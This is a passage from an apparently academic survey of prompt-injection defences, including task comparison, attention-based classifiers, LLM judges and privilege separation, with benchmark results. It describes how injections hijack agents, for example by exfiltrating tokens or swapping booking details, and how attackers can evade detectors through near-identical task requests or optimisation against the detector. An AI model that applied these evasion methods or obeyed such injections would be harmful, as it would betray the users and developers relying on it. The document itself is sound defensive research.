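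None of the other breakdowns gives a detection rate for every pairing of goal and method. Fomin's mixed categories don't pair each goal with each method. Chen and colleagues count combinations of goal, attack type and position, and Khodayari and colleagues' table of goals and techniques counts injections on the web, but neither gives a detection rate for each combination.

Filling in such a grid would take a lot of data. With 60 attacks per pairing, a detection rate near 50% is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. In a grid of 200 pairings, some apparent gaps would also be due to chance. Even if a detector's true rate were 95% everywhere, about two pairings would likely show a rate below 87%. Researchers would have to retest the weakest pairings on new attacks before concluding that the detector fails on them.

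## Alternatives to detectors trained on attack examples

Several defences depend less on training data than detectors trained on attack examples do, or not at all, so gaps in that data matter less for them. The critics' first premise, that combinations of attack goals and methods multiply, still holds for all of these defences, but they are designed so that a later step in the argument does not apply.

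### Comparing tasks instead of wording

Wang and colleagues designed PromptSleuth to look for an unauthorised task, however the attacker words it. Such a detector shouldn't need to have seen a particular combination of goal and method before, so the third premise, that detectors do poorly on unseen combinations, shouldn't apply to it.

PromptSleuth uses a general language model with no training on attacks, and works in three steps:

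1. The model summarises the developer's instructions as one or more "parent" tasks and the incoming text as "child" tasks. Each summary is two to five words long, such as "manage calendar".
2. It labels each pair of parent and child tasks as related or unrelated.
3. It groups the related tasks together. If a child task is left over, PromptSleuth flags the whole text.

In an application that manages email, a request to reply to a message is related to the application's task, but an order to send out an access token is not, even if the attacker calls it "retrieving a credential". A detector that scores the request and the instruction separately and then adds the scores can't learn whether the two match, which PromptSleuth checks directly.

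The paper gives two versions of the last step. With the prompt, the model should report an injection if any two tasks are unrelated, while the pseudocode flags a task only if it is unrelated to every other task. For an assistant that handles both email and travel, the first rule could flag a harmless request to send an email because email is unrelated to travel. The second could miss an injection with two related parts, such as finding a password and sending it to someone.

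Wang and colleagues tested PromptSleuth on AgentDojo and on their own benchmark, which adds emotional pressure, fictional framing, instructions inside structured data, and texts with several tasks. They compared it with three other defences. DataSentinel is a model fine-tuned to repeat a secret key, so that a missing key reveals an injection. SecAlign trains the protected model to ignore injected instructions. PromptArmor, like PromptSleuth, relies on prompting a general model.

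| Defence | Detection, own benchmark | False positives | Detection, AgentDojo | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 33.3% | 5.0% | 51.2% | <0.1% |
| SecAlign | 50.5% | 45.5% | 13.4% | 38.6% |
| PromptArmor | 91.8% | 9.3% | 88.3% | 3.6% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | 99.9% | 14.5% | 94.7% | 2.9% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | 99.9% | 0.1% | 96.6% | 2.4% |

DataSentinel had made no errors on its developers' own benchmark, so its results here are further evidence that success on one collection of attacks may not carry over to another. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a detector that classified its original dataset perfectly but missed 85 of 100 attacks after they changed the content and kept the same task structure. Akhi's detector did far better, catching every attack that used a familiar method in new wording. Wang and colleagues say little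 about how they altered the attacks, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

PromptSleuth's near-perfect score on the new benchmark probably overstates what it can do, because many of the attacks are requests plainly unrelated to the application's purpose, such as telling a translation tool to print a fixed word. AgentDojo is harder because some of its injections resemble the user's own request. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for the cheapest hotel and an attacker injects a request for the most expensive one. Both requests would be summarized as "book hotel". A summary this short omits details such as the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment, and an attacker may need to change only one of these. Such attacks aren't rare exceptions, since two of the six real vulnerabilities that Chang and colleagues classified involved instructions about the user's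 own task.

The method also needs a capable model. On a sample of 43 attacks and 57 harmless texts, GPT-4.1-mini made no errors, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano missed 44% of the attacks, often because it mistook data for tasks. GPT-5-mini nearly eliminated false alarms on the new benchmark, but took an average of 13.6 seconds per check, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4.1-mini. An attacker could also try to manipulate the summarising model, since it reads the hostile text. This model is prompted to treat the text as data, but Wang and colleagues report no tests of attacks aimed at PromptSleuth itself.

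### Attention to the authorised instruction

A detector can compare a text with the authorised task and still learn from training examples. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on labelled texts and also gives it information about how each text relates to the instruction that should take priority. That instruction is the system prompt when the user typed the text, and the user's request when the text is a tool's response.

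AlignSentinel also uses three labels instead of the usual two, because outside text often contains instructions that help with the task. For example, a grammar checker's output may include advice to use the active voice, and coupon search results may include instructions to enter a code at checkout. Only instructions that conflict with the task are labeled as attacks. The other two labels cover instructions that fit the task and text without relevant instructions.

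The classifier's input comes from the attention weights of the language model that reads the text. If the model has *L* layers with *H* attention heads each, every pair of tokens has *L* × *H* weights, one from each head. Let **z**<sub>*ij*</sub> be the list of weights from token *i* of the incoming text *x* to token *j* of the priority instruction *s*. The simpler version of AlignSentinel averages these lists over all pairs of tokens:

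**z̄** = (1 / |*x*||*s*|) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> **z**<sub>*ij*</sub>

Here |*x*| and |*s*| are the numbers of tokens. A small neural network then assigns the average to one of the three categories. The second version passes each **z**<sub>*ij*</sub> through an encoder before averaging, so an unusual pattern in a few tokens is less likely to be averaged out.

Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write the data for 80 imaginary agents in eight domains, including coding, shopping and teaching. They trained on eight of the ten agents in each domain and tested on the other two. Neither version missed more than 1% of the attacks or flagged more than 1% of the harmless texts in any domain.

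A DeBERTa text classifier trained on the same examples did almost as well as AlignSentinel on indirect injections, missing an average of about 5% of attacks across the eight domains and flagging under 1% of harmless texts. On direct injections, it missed about 17% of attacks and flagged about 13% of harmless texts. In those tests, the right label depends on a rule in the system prompt, such as a ban on code with infinite loops, and the text classifier apparently saw only the user's message. Much of AlignSentinel's advantage may therefore come from access to the rule rather than from using attention weights to represent it.

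The more informative tests use benchmarks from other researchers. Jia and colleagues trained on their own eight domains and tested on IHEval, which contains instructions that agree or conflict with higher-priority ones. With the simpler version, results across three language models were as follows:

| IHEval test | Conflicting inputs missed | Compatible inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| User messages that conflict with system rules | 10–16% | 2–8% |
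| Instructions in tool responses | 0–3% | 0% |

The version with the encoder made fewer errors. Jia and colleagues suggest that the first test was harder because IHEval's system prompts often contain a single rule, such as a ban on commas, while their own prompts describe an agent and set several rules.

On 100 examples from OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark of injections into ordinary language tasks, the simpler version missed no attacks but flagged 3%, 9% or 15% of the harmless inputs, depending on the language model. The encoder reduced these rates to 0%, 2% and 6% but missed up to 5% of the attacks. These are good results for a detector trained on synthetic data from a different source. However, the benchmark's five attack methods all leave the instruction readable, so it is much like tests that ordinary detectors also pass.

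AlignSentinel thus challenges the third premise but not the second, since its training data still covers only some combinations. Jia and colleagues also tested the fourth, that attackers can adapt with little effort, by optimising injections to control the language model and fool the simpler version of the detector at the same time. The share of attacks that the detector missed rose from zero to between 5% and 8%. But the injections also became less effective, and the share that controlled an undefended model fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. Doing both was harder than controlling the model alone, at least within the 50 optimisation steps that the researchers allowed, though a determined attacker could run many more.

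### Changing the input and comparing the answers

JailGuard, which Zhang and colleagues first described in 2023, is an older attempt to find something that attacks have in common. It makes several altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words or paraphrasing, sends each to the language model, and flags the input if the answers differ too much. The reasoning is that an attack often depends on precise wording, so small changes will break it in some copies, while a harmless question will get much the same answer each time.

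Comparing the main model's answers to altered copies of an input could catch attacks regardless of their goal or method, but this relies on attacks being more fragile than harmless text, which isn't always true. A plainly worded injection can still work after paraphrasing, so every copy may produce the same hijacked answer. Harmless requests for a story or a list of ideas can also produce very different answers. Each check takes a lot of compute because it requires several runs of the main model.

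### LLM judges

Developers of an LLM judge rely on a general model's broad knowledge of language to recognise combinations of attack goals and methods that nobody listed in advance. The judge has no set of labelled attacks, so an attacker can't exploit gaps in one.

Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, describe an LLM judge that protects the Singapore government's public-service chatbots. Its prompt divides the decision into stages. The model first sets aside any fictional, academic or code-based framing to find the core request, then sorts that request into a category, such as a routine workflow instruction, a factual overview, a detailed method of causing harm or an attempt to remove the chatbot's restrictions. Next, it drafts a verdict, criticises the draft and gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. The system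 converts the verdict and confidence into one of six scores from 0 to 1, so a developer can still choose a threshold.

The test set has 929 samples. The 770 harmless ones are real chatbot messages, including commands that look like attacks. The other 159 are attacks that GPT-4o wrote and refined against public-facing chatbots. The false-positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

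| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 15.7% | 4.8% | 0.04 |
| Protect AI | 39.6% | 17.3% | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 73.6% | 1.9% | 0.53 |
| Judge with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 86.8% | 3.9% | 1.52 |
| Judge with Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 4.8% | 2.02 |
| Judge with GPT-5.1 | 78.6% | 0.4% | 4.04 |

The two small classifiers did badly, while gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a developer's written safety policy, did almost as well as the judges. The judge used in Singapore runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the second-fastest of the judges tested.

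The study uses real harmless traffic, which is a strength, but several things favour the judge. Le and colleagues wrote its prompt and assembled the private test set. The attacks emphasise fictional framing, false emergencies and instructions hidden in code, and the judge is specifically prompted to strip away such framing. Many of the attacks seek harmful content, which Prompt Guard 2 is not meant to detect. None of the attacks is hidden in a document or tool response, so the results provide little evidence about indirect injection.

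Fomin tested judges on indirect injection, using Llama 3.1 8B with four prompts on 10,054 texts. Changing only the wording of the prompt raised detection from 11% to 93%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The prompt with the highest detection rate, which told the model to act as a security analyst, led it to flag 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. With the best prompt that Fomin considered usable, the model caught 46.0% of the injections at a 3.5% false-positive rate. Fomin's probe caught 68.2% at the same false-positive rate, even on datasets absent from its training.

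A model with 8 billion parameters is a weak judge by current standards, but prompt wording also affects stronger models, and no single wording is best for all of them. Before running BELLS-O, their benchmark of systems that screen text, Waibl and colleagues compared three prompts for judging plain harmful requests. Replacing a minimal instruction with a longer description of the job raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%.

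A developer therefore has to try several prompts on labelled examples and keep the best one. This also fits the detector to known attacks, although it changes the detector far less than training does and is less likely to produce a judge that merely memorises them. The chosen prompt could still do badly on a different kind of attack, and only a test on attacks that weren't used to choose it would show this.

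Having the model reason more doesn't reliably help. Le and colleagues found that turning on built-in reasoning lowered the F1 score of every judge they compared. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to explain its decisions in PromptSleuth, the share of attacks it missed rose from zero to 14.9%. Combining judges helped only sometimes. The best pair in the Singapore study raised F1 from 0.880 for GPT-5.1 alone to 0.896, but six of the ten pairs scored lower than the better of their two judges alone.

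### Dedicated detectors and general models on prompt injection

BELLS-O suggests that judges do not always generalise better than trained detectors. Waibl and colleagues tested five dedicated detectors and 14 general models used as judges on 2,228 prompts from two public datasets, deepset's and Prompt Injection Malignant. Among the detectors, PIGuard caught 92.1% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while Lakera Guard caught 95.6% but flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts. The best general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2% with a false-positive rate of 2.6%.

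This reverses the benchmark's jailbreak results, in which the dedicated detectors could barely separate harmful requests from harmless ones wrapped the same way. But training on examples was not enough by itself. Protect AI's LLM Guard caught about 63% of the injections, and the two Prompt Guard 2 models caught about 58% and 55%, all with false-positive rates under 1%. They missed more injections than the best general models did but raised fewer false alarms.

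The general models were at a disadvantage because the researchers asked them whether each prompt was harmful, not whether it was an injection, and an injection can ask for something harmless. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that asking about injection instead might narrow the gap. Fomin's experiment suggests that the effect could be large, though it might also cause more false alarms.

The averages also hide a big difference between the two datasets. The 95% interval for gpt-oss-120b's detection rate, 65.8% to 72.6%, is too narrow for the model to have caught about 69% of the attacks in each dataset. The two rates must be roughly 50 points apart. A ranking based on two such different datasets could easily change if a third were added.

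PIGuard may have had its own advantage, because its developers trained it on 20 public datasets and both test sets are public. If the training data included some of the same prompts, or others from the same sources, part of PIGuard's lead would come from familiarity with that material. It is unclear whether the data did overlap, but the concern is real because in Liu's tests PIGuard did far better on BIPIA, a source it had trained on, than on AgentDojo.

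BELLS-O therefore shows that a small trained detector can beat much larger general models on some injections, at a fraction of the cost. It doesn't show that PIGuard would beat them on new kinds of injection, which the combinatorial argument concerns.

### Limiting what injected text can do

All these defences still have to recognise attacks. Jacob and colleagues propose *type-directed privilege separation*, which doesn't need to recognise them because it prevents injected instructions from reaching the part of the system that chooses actions. A developer who accepts all four premises can therefore still use it.

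The design builds on Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern from 2023, in which only a quarantined model reads untrusted text and only a privileged model can take actions. The quarantined model can store its output in a variable that the privileged model can pass to the user but cannot read. This works for summarising an email, but not for tasks where the next action depends on what the email says.

Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model send the privileged model a message containing only four types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can hold a new instruction. The message can contain several values, but the developer limits its length because an attacker could otherwise use a long series of numbers to spell out text.

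In their shopping agent, for example, the quarantined model reads each product review and returns two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median of each score across all reviews, along with the number of reviews. However many goals, methods and wordings attackers combine, each review can produce only 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of scores.

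The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model selects the other person's available times from a fixed list and puts any description of the meeting in a sealed variable.

The third agent fixes software bugs and needs a more elaborate message. The quarantined model reads the bug report, explores the code, and returns a category of bug, an estimate of the repair's size, and a list of suspicious places in the code by file and line number. A planning model that never sees the report uses this message to write three possible repair plans. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, picks a plan but returns only its number. The privileged model then carries out the chosen plan on a clean copy of the code.

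The researchers tested each agent with and without the defence. "Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

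The defence did not measurably reduce performance in the first two tasks, but with it the bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer bugs. A category and some line numbers cannot convey everything in a bug report, such as what the software should have done. The shopping result offers limited reassurance, because even the undefended agent completed only about a fifth of its tasks.

The zeros in the last column are weak evidence on their own, because the researchers used one fixed injection for each agent. The defence's structure is a stronger reason to expect it to work. Even if a new attack method takes over the quarantined model completely, that model can still send only the permitted values, and a detector offers no comparable guarantee.

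The guarantee covers injected instructions but not false information. A dishonest review can cause the quarantined model to return a low score, and a misleading bug report can lead to a repair in the wrong file. Using the median limits the effect of a single review, but not of many fake ones. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem because the agent is still performing the task it was given.

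Sealed text also has to stay sealed after the system stores it. The scheduling agent copies the meeting description into the user's calendar, which the privileged model reads when it arranges meetings. If a later run showed the model the attacker's description as ordinary calendar text, an injection could get through. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the description marked as untrusted wherever the system stored it. The experiments don't test this, because each scheduling run arranges only one meeting.

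Developers must also design the permitted message separately for each application, which took Jacob and colleagues considerable trial and error for the bug-fixing agent. The approach suits tasks where a few numbers or choices are enough to decide the next action. It is much less suited to open-ended requests, such as following the instructions in a document, where the developer would have to list in advance every step the document might legitimately require.
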